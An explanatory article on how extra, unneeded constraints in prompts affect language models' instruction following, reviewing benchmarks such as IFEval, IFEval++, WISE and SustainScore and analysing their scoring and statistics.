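# Distracting constraints and the reliability of instruction following in language models

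## What is a distracting constraint, and what counts as failing it?

A distracting constraint is an extra requirement in a request that the task does not need and that a language model can meet along with everything else in the request. Researchers study these constraints because adding one may cause a model to mishandle a request it would otherwise handle correctly. This research is part of the study of instruction following, a model's ability to give answers that fit what a person asked for.

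A prompt is the text a person gives a language model. It usually contains a task, which is the work the person wants from the model, and often some constraints, which are stated requirements on the answer, such as a minimum length or a banned word. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. A user asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well. Writing the post is the task, and the minimum length is an original constraint, because it was in the prompt from the start. The user then adds "format the response as plain text with paragraphs separated by a single blank line". This added sentence is the distracting constraint, because a post about sleep doesn't need it and a writer can follow it at any length.

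The added constraint is compatible with the original one if some answer meets both. A model that would otherwise have used headings and bullet points in the post now has to fill 400 words with plain paragraphs, which may be a little harder. A distracting constraint is harmless in the sense that the model can still meet every original requirement, though doing so may take more effort.

### How a program scores an answer

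*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test limited to "verifiable instructions". These are constraints for which a short, deterministic program, called a checker, can determine whether an answer complies. A checker can test whether a post has 400 words, but whether it has "a funny tone" is a matter of taste. Zhou, Lu and colleagues chose this approach because, they argued, human raters are slow and expensive, and a second language model acting as judge introduces its own errors. For the sleep post, the checker counts words and compares the count with 400.

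IFEval has 25 types of constraint, covering keywords, length, the language of the answer, capital letters, punctuation, layout, and opening or closing phrases. To make the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple request, used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, had the rest rephrased for variety and then edited every prompt by hand. The finished set has 541 prompts. A sample prompt in *IFEval*, a UK government documentation page for people who run the test, has three constraints: no commas, at least three highlighted sections and a word count.

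Dong and colleagues describe each test case as having three parts: the prompt, the checker, and the settings that specify what to check. In the sleep example, the settings are the relation "at least" and the number 400. They have to change if the prompt is rewritten to ask for around 450 words, but not if someone adds the sentence about plain text and blank lines. With that sentence added, the checker still counts words and does not check the layout. Dong and colleagues score distracting constraints this way in IFEval++, their extension of the test.

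Let *c*(*y*) be 1 if answer *y* meets constraint *c* and 0 if it does not. For a prompt with scored constraints *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, the answer passes when the product *c*₁(*y*) × … × *c*ₘ(*y*) equals 1, so missing one constraint fails the whole prompt. Strict accuracy is the share of prompts that pass. IFEval also has a more lenient measure, the share of individual constraints met across all prompts. An answer that meets two of three constraints gets two thirds credit on this measure but none towards strict accuracy.

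"Strict" has a second meaning in IFEval, which is that the checker takes the answer exactly as it stands. That can be unfair. Suppose the user wants an email to end with the words "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts them in bold type. The asterisks that produce the bold type break the match, and the checker records a failure that no reader would. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute a loose score as well. It tries three edits on the answer: removing the asterisks, the first line or the last line. Alone and in combination, and counting the untouched answer, these give eight versions, and the answer passes if any one of them does. The loose score errs in the other direction. An answer that overruns a limit of 400 words may pass because the program has cut off its opening line. (With a minimum of 400 words the cuts cannot help, since they only shorten the text.)

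Checkers can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues found an IFEval prompt that required the "#" character at least four times, but its checker recognised only the letters a to z. Another prompt required the letter o at least six times, while its settings specified fewer than six. The researchers repaired such cases before testing any models. These repairs are especially important here because a faulty checker can produce results that look the same as failure on a distracting constraint.

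A larger gap is that IFEval does not check whether the response does the task. One of its prompts is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer names John Gamgee and passes because it is short enough, but an answer with any other name would pass too. Four hundred words of nonsense would satisfy the checker for the sleep post. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend the method by arguing that meeting the constraints is necessary, though not sufficient, for following the prompt. Some later tests narrow the gap. The report *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a version of the scoring that gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, heavily repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever constraints it meets. This rule catches only gross failures, so a fluent post full of bad advice about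 sleep would still pass.

### What can happen to the sleep post

When a prompt has one original constraint and one added constraint, an answer can meet both, only the original, only the added one, or neither. The model can also openly decline part of the request.

| Outcome | At least 400 words | Plain text, single blank lines | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both met | Met | Met | None |
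| Only the addition missed | Met | Missed | A minute of reformatting, or more if other software depends on the layout |
| Only the original missed | Missed | Met | A tidy post that is too short; the user has to notice, then extend it or ask again |
| Both missed | Missed | Missed | Both repairs, though the visible mess may prompt a closer look |
| Open refusal | Declined, with a notice | Met or missed | The missing words, but no time lost in discovering that they are missing |

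In most research on the subject, "failing a distracting constraint" means that the model met the 400-word requirement before the addition but misses it afterwards. The phrase could also reasonably describe a model that ignores the blank lines. A 350-word post in reply to the longer prompt is no evidence about the addition if the model also wrote 350 words in reply to the shorter one. Even a single pair of answers that differ proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

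A test that scores only the original constraint counts the first two rows of the table as passes. This is sensible for measuring distraction, since responses are scored the same way with and without the added constraint. But it is lenient from the user's point of view, because someone who feeds the post into a program that splits paragraphs at blank lines may care more about the layout than the length.

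The table also separates silent omissions, where the model leaves a requirement unmet without saying so, from open refusals, where it states what it has not done. A word count cannot distinguish the two. If a post stops at 300 words and a note at the end explains this, the checker counts 300 words, or slightly more with the note, and records the same failure as it would for a silent omission. For the user the difference can be large. Words are easy to count, but few people will check line by line whether a long summary contains only claims its source supports, so a silent omission there may never be noticed.

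Strict scoring gives a model no credit for such candour, and sometimes penalises it. For example, IFEval includes a constraint that the entire output be in JSON, a data format that other programs read. A sentence of explanation outside the JSON breaks that constraint. The loose score can remove the penalty, though it still gives no credit, because some of its edited versions drop the first or last line, where a model would most naturally put the explanation. Refusal is still not a good answer to the sleep prompt, because the model can meet both requirements and the user has every reason to expect both.

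### When an added sentence calls for obedience

So far, the sentence about plain text has come from a user who meant it as an instruction. The same sentence can reach a model in other ways, and the right response depends on how it arrives.

The simplest case is a user request that is compatible with the task but not needed for it. The model should meet the request even if the reason is trivial or unstated, because a model that chose which of a user's harmless requests to follow would be harder to use than one that followed them all.

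A self-evident constraint is a special case of this. Suppose a model has written a good post on sleep, in plain text with single blank lines, without being told what layout to use. The user then gives it the same task again, but this time requires that layout. Since the model has already met the requirement unprompted, inability is unlikely to explain a failure. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes its constraints from answers in which the model had solved the task. Its measure, SustainScore, records whether the model still solves the task when those constraints are added. It does not score whether the model meets the constraints, whereas IFEval scores only that.

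A rule that does not apply is different, because the model should skip it. For example, the prompt might say that posts for the email newsletter must be in plain text, while the user wants this post for a website with headings. Following the plain-text rule would then be a mistake. The model need not mention that it skipped the rule, since the rule required nothing in this case. In a survey of existing tests, Dong and colleagues note that one called RuleBench puts if–then rules of this sort into prompts, whereas the constraints in other tests apply unconditionally.

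Another kind of distracting constraint is instruction-like text in data, which is wording inside a document that looks like an order but does not come from the person giving the task. Suppose a user pastes in a finished draft about sleep and asks for a Spanish translation, and the draft contains an editor's comment, "plain text only, please", meant for a colleague. The model should translate the comment along with the rest of the draft and not act on it. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose test DistractionIF covers this situation, lists ordinary sources of such text, including editorial notes like "(revise this paragraph)", leftover interface labels like "Output as JSON", and side remarks in emails and meeting notes. It distinguishes such text from prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants commands in a document for a model to carry out.

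Strictly speaking, only the user's compatible request and the self-evident constraint are distracting constraints. The answer doesn't have to satisfy the inapplicable rule or the editor's comment, so a model goes wrong by acting on them. Whether a model should follow a sentence therefore depends less on its wording than on who wrote it, for whom, and whether its condition holds.

All these cases differ from constraints that contradict each other. Dong and colleagues give the example of a prompt that requires more than ten sentences and fewer than eight words. No answer can satisfy it, so we can't learn anything about the model from a failure. Contradictions are easy to create by accident. IFEval contained prompts that told the model to repeat the request word for word, commas included, and to use no commas. The sentence about blank lines would also create contradictions in some other prompts,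 because one of IFEval's constraints requires a row of three asterisks between paragraphs, and another requires highlighted passages, which plain text does not allow. An addition that is harmless in the sleep post can therefore be impossible to follow elsewhere, so anyone who builds a test from such additions has to check each one against the prompt it joins. When a real user writes a contradictory prompt, the most useful reply is probably to refuse openly and point out the conflict.

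### Why a trivial slip might matter

Hardly anyone minds how many blank lines a blog post about sleep has, and a 385-word post is not much worse than a 400-word one. Why, then, should a model's slip on an unimportant requirement be evidence of how it handles the ones that matter?

Researchers use word counts and commas partly because programs can check them easily and without dispute. Nobody claims that these are the requirements users care about most. Dong and colleagues also argue that a model must handle simple instructions reliably before it can handle longer and more complicated ones. If they are right, failure on simple instructions suggests that a model will be unreliable on complicated ones too, though success doesn't guarantee that it will handle them. In the sleep post example, the model could write 400 words, the user still wanted them, and the new sentence gave no reason to write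 fewer. If a model misses the required length under those conditions, that raises the question of whether it could also fail to follow an instruction to leave out a patient's name.

A model that misses a word count may still follow more important instructions. People guard some requirements more closely than others. For example, a copy editor who loses count of words may never print a client's telephone number. Training may have taught models to do something similar. But in many prompts the important requirement and the trivial one are both ordinary sentences, and nothing shows which matters more to the user. Small slips are evidence of large ones only if the same models make both for the same reasons, and checking word counts alone cannot establish that.

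## Does passing one version of a prompt predict passing the next?

Adding a distracting constraint is one of many small changes that can make a model fail a prompt it would otherwise pass. The user who wants a post about sleep might also reword the request or ask for 450 words instead of 400, and a dependable model would handle any of these changes, including the added sentence about plain text. Dong and colleagues call prompts that differ this little "cousin prompts". IFEval++ has 541 groups of ten prompts, each made up of one original IFEval prompt and nine cousins. A third of the cousins carry a distracting constraint.

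Their measure, reliable@k, is the share of groups of *k* cousins in which the model passes every prompt. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passes 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups of ten. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, passes 58.0% of the originals and 22.2% of the groups. These are relative falls of 18.3% and 61.8%. Some fall is inevitable when a model has to pass ten prompts instead of one.

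### Ten passes in a row

If a model passes each prompt with probability *p*, and failing one prompt in a group of ten makes it no more likely to fail another, it passes all ten with probability *p*¹⁰. For GPT-5 that is 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%. The table compares the calculated scores with those Dong and colleagues observed.

| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | All ten passed, if failures were independent | Observed reliable@10 | Groups passed in full, among those where the model passed the original |
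|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | 78.4% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 44% | 71.0% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 58.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 0.8% | 27.9% | 45% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% | 38% |

Every model does better than it would if its failures were independent, and the weakest models do far better. Failures must therefore cluster, so that a model tends to fail several prompts in some groups and none in others. If GPT-5 is as accurate on the cousins as on the originals, it fails about 222 of the 5,410 prompts. Scattered at random, those failures would affect about 185 groups, but they affect only 117, with an average of nearly two failures in each. The cousins are probably somewhat harder than the originals, in which case those 117 groups contain more failures and the clustering is stronger.

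This is because groups differ in difficulty. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's chance of passing a prompt in group *i*. The expected reliable@10 is the average of *p*ᵢ¹⁰, which is at least as large as the tenth power of the average *p*ᵢ. The two are equal only when all groups are equally hard. For example, if a model always passes prompts in half the groups and has a 92% chance on each prompt in the other half, its accuracy is 96%. If every prompt had an independent 96% chance of being passed, the expected reliable@10 would be 66%, but for this model it is 72%.

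Some of the difference in difficulty comes from the type of constraint. Dong and colleagues averaged results over six strong models and found that prompts asking for a title drop only from 99.1% accuracy to 96.0% on reliable@10. Prompts that require the whole answer in capital letters drop from 79.7% to 38.7%, and prompts that require JSON from 92.5% to 56.8%. Failures also cluster within a single type. GPT-5 has an accuracy of 96.0% on word counts, so its reliable@10 would be 66% if failures were independent, but it is 88.0%.

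Part of the fall from accuracy to reliable@10 therefore comes from how reliable@10 is calculated. The original prompt is one of the ten, so reliable@10 can never exceed accuracy, and a model with any failures will almost certainly score lower. If failures were independent, GPT-5's relative fall would have been 31% and Qwen3-0.6B's 99%. A weak model loses more than a strong one from the arithmetic alone, so its larger fall does not show that it is more sensitive to wording. The size of the fall also depends on how many cousins the test includes. When Dong and colleagues used only rewordings and raised *k* to 16, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores at first, but GPT-4.1 mini pulled ahead as *k* grew.

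An all-pass score also magnifies mistakes in the test. If one in a hundred cousin prompts had an impossible requirement, and these were spread randomly across the groups, about 9% of groups would contain at least one and no model could pass them. The true share is probably much smaller, because the program Dong and colleagues used to screen the cousin prompts caught 99.9% of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

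Pairs of prompts show more directly how well one pass predicts the next. For rewordings, reliable@2 is 93.3% for GPT-5 and 47.5% for Qwen3-0.6B. If each pair is the original and one rewording, GPT-5 passes the rewording in 97% of the cases where it passed the original, and Qwen3-0.6B in 82%. If the rewordings are also as hard as the originals, GPT-5 passes about 63% of rewordings after failing the original, and Qwen3-0.6B about 25%. A pass is therefore good evidence about the next prompt, especially for Qwen3-0.6B. But even with a 97% chance of passing each close variant, someone who sends thousands of them will regularly see failures.

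### Separating chance from wording

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a failure on a cousin prompt may have nothing to do with its wording. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this inconsistency called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that a model succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a test can pick out the version that works, but a customer who wants to change a flight gets only one attempt.

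To estimate pass^k, a researcher runs a task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 2, that is 28/45, or 62%. The estimate of pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%, because only one of the 45 pairs consists of two failures.

τ-bench tests agents, which are models that can use software tools, in customer service. The agent talks to a customer whom another language model plays, while following a written policy. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Independent failures would have given 2%, so failures cluster here as well. The simulated customer improvises, however, and may put the same request differently each time. This version of pass^k therefore mixes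 chance with wording, whereas repeated runs of a fixed prompt isolate chance.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the success rate in a single run. The result is the chance that the other attempts succeed, given that one did. The last column of the table above shows the same calculation for cousin prompts. Dividing makes models of different ability easier to compare, but accuracy still affects the ratio, which is *p*ᵏ⁻¹ if the attempts are independent.

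Dong and colleagues compared the two kinds of inconsistency in four models. They ran every original IFEval prompt ten times at temperature 1, a setting at which the model samples its words with some randomness. Llama-3.3-70B had an ordinary accuracy of 92.1%. It passed all ten runs on 85.6% of the prompts, a drop of 6.5 points, while its reliable@10 across cousin prompts was 71.0%, a drop of 21.1 points. The corresponding drops were 16.6 and 28.8 points for Qwen3-8B, and 20.0 and 38.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. All four models did worse on ten cousins than on ten repetitions, but in the three smaller models the loss from repetition was more than half the loss from cousins.

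Subtracting one loss from the other would not isolate the effect of wording. Dong and colleagues ran the cousin prompts with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so those scores contain no sampling noise. Many of the cousin prompts also ask for something slightly different and may be harder.

A cleaner test would run every cousin several times with the same sampling settings. Suppose the sleep prompt passes nine times in ten and the version with the plain-text sentence passes five times in ten. That would be some evidence that the addition matters, and strong evidence if the pattern held across many prompts. If wording made no difference, the chance of all ten runs passing would be the same whether they used ten cousins or repeated one prompt. The difficulty is that ten runs of every prompt in IFEval++ would take 54,100 answers instead of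 5,410.

### From 600 words to 610

Changing a number in a constraint is an even smaller edit than adding a sentence. Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" and "around". They gave the resulting 10,944 prompts to Qwen3-8B. The pass rate fluctuated sharply between neighbouring limits, and changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail. Results were least stable with "around", and the larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too.

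The change from 600 to 610 is informative because it loosens the requirement. Any answer that meets the limit of 600 also meets the limit of 610, so a model that fails only at 610 must have written a different, longer answer, which greater difficulty cannot explain. The exact size of the jumps is weaker evidence. Each pass rate on the curve is based on 48 prompts, so one changed result moves it by about two percentage points. Without repeated sampling, the sweep also can't distinguish the effect of the number 610 from the effect of any change to the prompt.

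If models differ in this kind of stability, a ranking by accuracy may mislead someone choosing between them. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranks 17th of 26 open models on IFEval accuracy but 7th on reliable@10. Qwen3-8B has higher accuracy than Gemma-3-27B (87.6% versus 84.3%) but lower reliable@10 (58.8% versus 61.6%). Dong and colleagues conclude that reliability across cousins is a "second-order property" that accuracy does not capture.

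The jump of ten places exaggerates the difference, because the models from second to eighth place on reliable@10 lie within 2.2 points of each other. That is about 12 groups out of 541, so a few groups can move a model several places. Llama-3.3-70B leads the open models on both accuracy and reliable@10, and Qwen3-0.6B comes last on both. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide to which models are much more reliable than others, but it doesn't help much in choosing among models with similar scores.

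### One requirement in several wordings

The cousin prompts in IFEval++ often change what the user wants as well as the wording. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of the constraint. Their test, WISE, has 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, each with a target of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Up to thirteen models from seven providers answered each task three times per wording, and a checker counted every word in the visible answer. The main results cover eleven models, for scoring-related reasons explained below.

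| Wording, with a target of eight words | Answers with exactly the right count | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words" | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| "Answer using exactly 8 words" | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly 8 words" | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| "Never use more or fewer than 8 words" | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than 8 words" | 39.0% | 1.00 |
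| "Avoid using any number of words other than 8" | 28.9% | 2.96 |

The plain instruction succeeds 49.5% of the time and the worst wording 28.9%. The 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from 13 to 29 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. Negative phrasing alone doesn't explain it either, because "do not fail to" does not lower the success rate. The two indirect wordings that do little or no harm both keep the phrase "exactly 8 words". That may be why they do so little harm, although Zhan and colleagues did not vary the phrase on its own.

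They tested length and position on nine models, which scored 54.9% with the plain instruction. A longer positive version, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", scored 48.2%. Another positive version was clear but put the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N"). It scored 36.7%, only 2.9 points above the awkward "avoid" wording.

The averages hide large differences between models, and no wording was hardest for every model. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.7% with the plain instruction, 83.0% with "avoid" and 35.7% with the number at the end. Putting the number at the end barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, which went from 59.3% to 60.0%, while "avoid" lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 49.3% to 5.0%.

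These results complicate the study of distracting constraints, because adding a sentence changes the form of a prompt as well as its content. The original sleep prompt ends with the 400-word minimum, while the version with the added constraint is longer and ends with the layout request. If the post then comes out too short, the cause could be the extra requirement, the prompt's new length or the new order. Comparison with a reworded prompt helps to separate these causes, and Qi and colleagues use paraphrased prompts as a control in their work on SustainScore. On IFEval++, most models do better with three rewordings than with three distracting constraints, so the added constraints probably do some harm beyond the effect of changing the wording.

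Wording also affects which model looks best. Zhan and colleagues tried four more instructions that told models to avoid or exclude other word counts, and all four scored below the plain instruction. The lowest score was 18.7%, for "Use no word count except N". Under this wording, 24.1% of model pairs swapped order. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

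Some pairs of models would swap order even if the wording stayed the same, and WISE makes it possible to estimate how many. Zhan and colleagues ran the plain instruction twice, in separate experiments. The overall success rates were nearly identical, at 49.5% and 49.2%, but 5 of the 55 pairs of models (9%) changed order. The worst wording reversed 13 of 54 pairs (24.1%, leaving out one tie), which is well above what repetition produces. The mildest of the five avoidance wordings reversed 7.4%, no more than repetition does. However, four of the 13 reversals under the worst wording are between models that both score under 5% with it, where the order hardly matters.

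The effect extends beyond exact word counts, but its strength varies. When six models had to use a given keyword exactly once, they succeeded 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction and 44.3% with an "avoid" version, mostly because they left the keyword out. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the "avoid" version lowered success from 89.4% to 80.6%. For a strict JSON format, it instead raised success from 13.1% to 20.6%. Almost all of that rise came from GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% to 55.0%, while DeepSeek Chat fell from 70.7% to 62.3%.

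The models' mistakes don't seem to come from unclear wording. Five people judged whether six of the instructions required exactly the stated number of words, and for each wording at least 90% of the judgements were "yes". The judges were unanimous about both the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet models did 12.2 points worse with the second. Five judges are too few to detect subtle differences in how natural the sentences sound, but enough to rule out widespread misunderstanding.

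### Is the scoring at fault?

Researchers studied prompt formats before they studied cousin prompts, and several groups reported large effects in 2023 and 2024. Mizrahi and colleagues found substantial differences in accuracy between variants of the same prompt, and Voronov and colleagues found that no single format was best for all models. In one case, labelling the options of a multiple-choice science test with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models. *POSIX* (2024) proposed an index of prompt sensitivity and criticised standard tests for not measuring it, since users would prefer the less sensitive of two equally accurate models. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) set the task of predicting which variants of a prompt will work, and reported that models can write variants but can't tell which are the most effective.

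Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. On multiple-choice questions, many older tests scored the option to which the model gave the highest probability, not the answer it wrote. On open questions, they searched the model's text for a set form of words. A correct answer in an unexpected form could therefore be marked wrong, and different prompts elicit different forms.

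To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Under the older scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on the multiple-choice science test had ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, however, a program that could recognise equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

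This is a strong objection to the older format studies, but a much weaker one to tests of word counts. In WISE, the user asked GPT-5.5 for the chemical symbol for gold in five words. It answered "Gold's chemical symbol is Au" to the plain instruction and "Au" to "Use no word count except 5". Both answers are correct, so a judge that looked only at meaning would record perfect stability and miss that the second answer has one word instead of five. Similarly, a 385-word post falls short of a 400-word minimum even if the judge accepts synonyms.

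Word counting can still produce scoring artefacts. The WISE checker counts headings and introductory phrases, so a model would lose credit for a harmless opening such as "Here is the answer". But in the experiment with the avoidance and exclusion wordings, such openings appeared in fewer than 0.4% of answers under every wording. The checker's strictness matters more, because the average error with the plain instruction is under one word, so many failures are near misses that few users would notice. The smaller gap for a range of 8 to 12 words suggests that a more tolerant checker would reduce the measured sensitivity but not eliminate it.

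Measurement faults may have affected some of these results. The recorded answers from two Gemini models averaged about three words whatever the target, and Zhan and colleagues could not rule out that their own software had lost part of the text. They therefore left both models out of the main comparisons, which cover eleven of the thirteen models. The JSON results are also doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero under all three wordings, which is unlikely to reflect its ability. It may have wrapped valid JSON in the formatting marks that chat programs use to display code, which the strict checker would reject. IFEval++ also uses strict scoring, so the same concern applies there.

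Hua and colleagues' data also contain more instability than their averages suggest. Average accuracy can stay the same while the model gets different questions wrong under each template. People checked the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some of the twelve templates and wrong under others. The share was 32% on the mathematics problems, where the program and the judge gave almost equally stable rankings. Better matching would not remove these changes, because the answers themselves changed between right and wrong.

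## Does an added constraint spoil the answer to the task?

IFEval and IFEval++ check only whether a response meets the constraints. To learn whether an added constraint makes the answer worse, researchers have to score the task with and without it. Several groups have done this with maths problems, factual questions, computer programs and written explanations. Most report lower scores with the constraint, although some of the largest drops partly reflect how the researchers selected the tasks or read the answers.

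### Solving the same problem again

To compute SustainScore, a measure they introduced, Qi and colleagues first give a model a set of tasks with no added constraints and discard the ones it gets wrong. They then turn features of each correct answer into five self-evident constraints. Scripts produce one about length and one about a keyword. A language model, Qwen3-32B, writes the other three by describing the answer's method, style and structure and wording each description as an instruction. The original model then gets the same task again with the five constraints attached in random order. Qi and colleagues checked 200 constraints by hand and found that 195 matched the answers they came from.

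Let *S* be the set of tasks that model *M* solves at first, and let *C*ₓ be the constraints taken from its correct answer to task *x*. Let *J*ₓ(*y*) be 1 if answer *y* solves the task and 0 if it does not. Then

SustainScore = (1/|*S*|) Σ *J*ₓ(*M*(*x* ⊕ *C*ₓ)),

where the sum runs over all tasks in *S* and ⊕ means attaching the constraints to the task. A model that solves 800 problems at first, and 720 of those again with constraints, scores 90%.

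Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,000 maths problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions and just over 300 programming tasks. A multi-hop question requires the model to combine several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. The table gives SustainScore for four of the models.

| Model | Maths | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
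| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 64.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest average of all 21 models. Without constraints, it and GPT-4.1 mini each solve 77.1% of the programming tasks, but GPT-4.1 mini fails almost half of those once the constraints are added, even though it scores 90.9% on IFEval. GLM-Z1-32B also scores above 90% on IFEval, yet the share of its solved tasks that it still solves with constraints is barely higher than that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a far smaller model that scores 53.8% on IFEval.

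Some failures are surprisingly basic. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The added constraints required at least 18 sentences, clear headings and no use of the word "metal". Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46 and wrote out the addition, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

In a separate test on maths, eight models had to include between one and sixteen keywords. On average they met over 94% of the keyword requirements but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the fall came with the first five keywords, and adding more made little further difference. The number of constraints seems to matter less than whether there are any. On maths, the 15 smaller models averaged 87.0% with all five types of constraint and 87.5% with a length constraint alone. One explanation is that each model has a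 limited number of problems it can only just solve, and almost any change to the prompt is enough to make it fail them.

### How much of the loss do the constraints cause?

Because SustainScore covers only tasks that the model solved at first, a model can only lose points on it. Suppose a model always solves 60 problems out of 100, never solves 20, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 20. It will solve about 70 on the first attempt. If adding constraints doesn't change its chances, it will again solve about 70, but only about 65 of them will be problems it solved before. Its SustainScore will be about 65/70, or 93%, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of solving task *i* and the constraints have no effect, the expected score is about Σ*p*ᵢ² / Σ*p*ᵢ, which is below 100% unless every *p*ᵢ is 0 or 1.

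Qi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so repeating an identical prompt would give nearly the same answer. A small change to the prompt can still change the answer to a borderline problem from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and SustainScore counts only the changes from right to wrong.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It compares six open models' free-form answers with their answers to prompts that asked for a format such as JSON. The format request turned 24.1% of the correct answers into wrong ones, but overall accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, so more than a quarter of the wrong answers must have become right. A SustainScore-style calculation on the same data would give about 76%, even though the net loss was only four percentage points.

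Qi and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two effects. They used a language model to expand each maths problem to the length of the constrained prompt without changing its meaning, then tested six models on this paraphrase. The last column below divides the loss from the paraphrase by the loss from the constraints.

| Model | SustainScore with paraphrase only | SustainScore with constraints | Paraphrase loss as a share of constraint loss |
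|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 48% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 21% |

Qi and colleagues call the drop under paraphrase "negligible" and attribute the losses to the constraints. Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. Qwen3-32B loses 4.5 points when the problem is merely longer and 8.7 points when it has constraints, so about half of its loss needs no constraint to explain it. For four of the six models the share is half or more. What remains is between 2.9 and 8.0 points, which for Qwen3-32B means about 36 of the 859 problems it had solved. The constraints probably do cause a loss on maths, but a modest one. (If the language model garbled a few problems while expanding them, the paraphrase figures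 are slightly too low and the constraints deserve a little more of the blame.)

The control covers only maths. Multi-hop questions are harder for these models and probably include more borderline cases, so the selection effect there may be larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 45.1% of the multi-hop questions correctly without constraints. With constraints, it got 15% of those wrong, or 6.8% of all the questions. If it also solved about one in eight of the questions it had first missed, its overall accuracy would be unchanged. Its score of 85.0%, the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct, is therefore weak evidence of net harm.

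Newly solved tasks could not offset GPT-4.1 mini's losses on code. It solved 77.1% of the programming tasks without the added constraints, and it still solved 50.8% of those with them, which is 39.2% of all the tasks. Even if it had also solved every task it first failed, its accuracy with constraints would be 62.1%, a fall of 15 points. Something about the constraints made its programs fail, though the cause was not necessarily worse reasoning.

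### Right answers that fail the test

In one recorded failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", which determines whether two ranges of numbers overlap. An added constraint required the function or variable names to include the word "close". The model wrote correct logic but named the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting". This broke the original constraint on the function's name, so a test that calls the function by that name cannot find it. Using "close" in a variable name would have met both requirements.

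Renaming could account for part of the low scores on code. When Qi and colleagues gave the 15 smaller models one constraint at a time, the average SustainScore on code was 87.4% with a structure constraint but 70.0% with a keyword constraint. They suggest that keyword rules may disrupt a program's logic, but a required keyword would also lower the score if the model put it in a function's name.

Maths answers can fail for similar reasons, such as a missing unit or marker in front of the final number. Qi and colleagues used a language model to judge which failed answers were correct in substance. Models that answer directly mostly made reasoning errors, whereas models that reason at length often reached the right answer but presented it in a form the scorer rejected.

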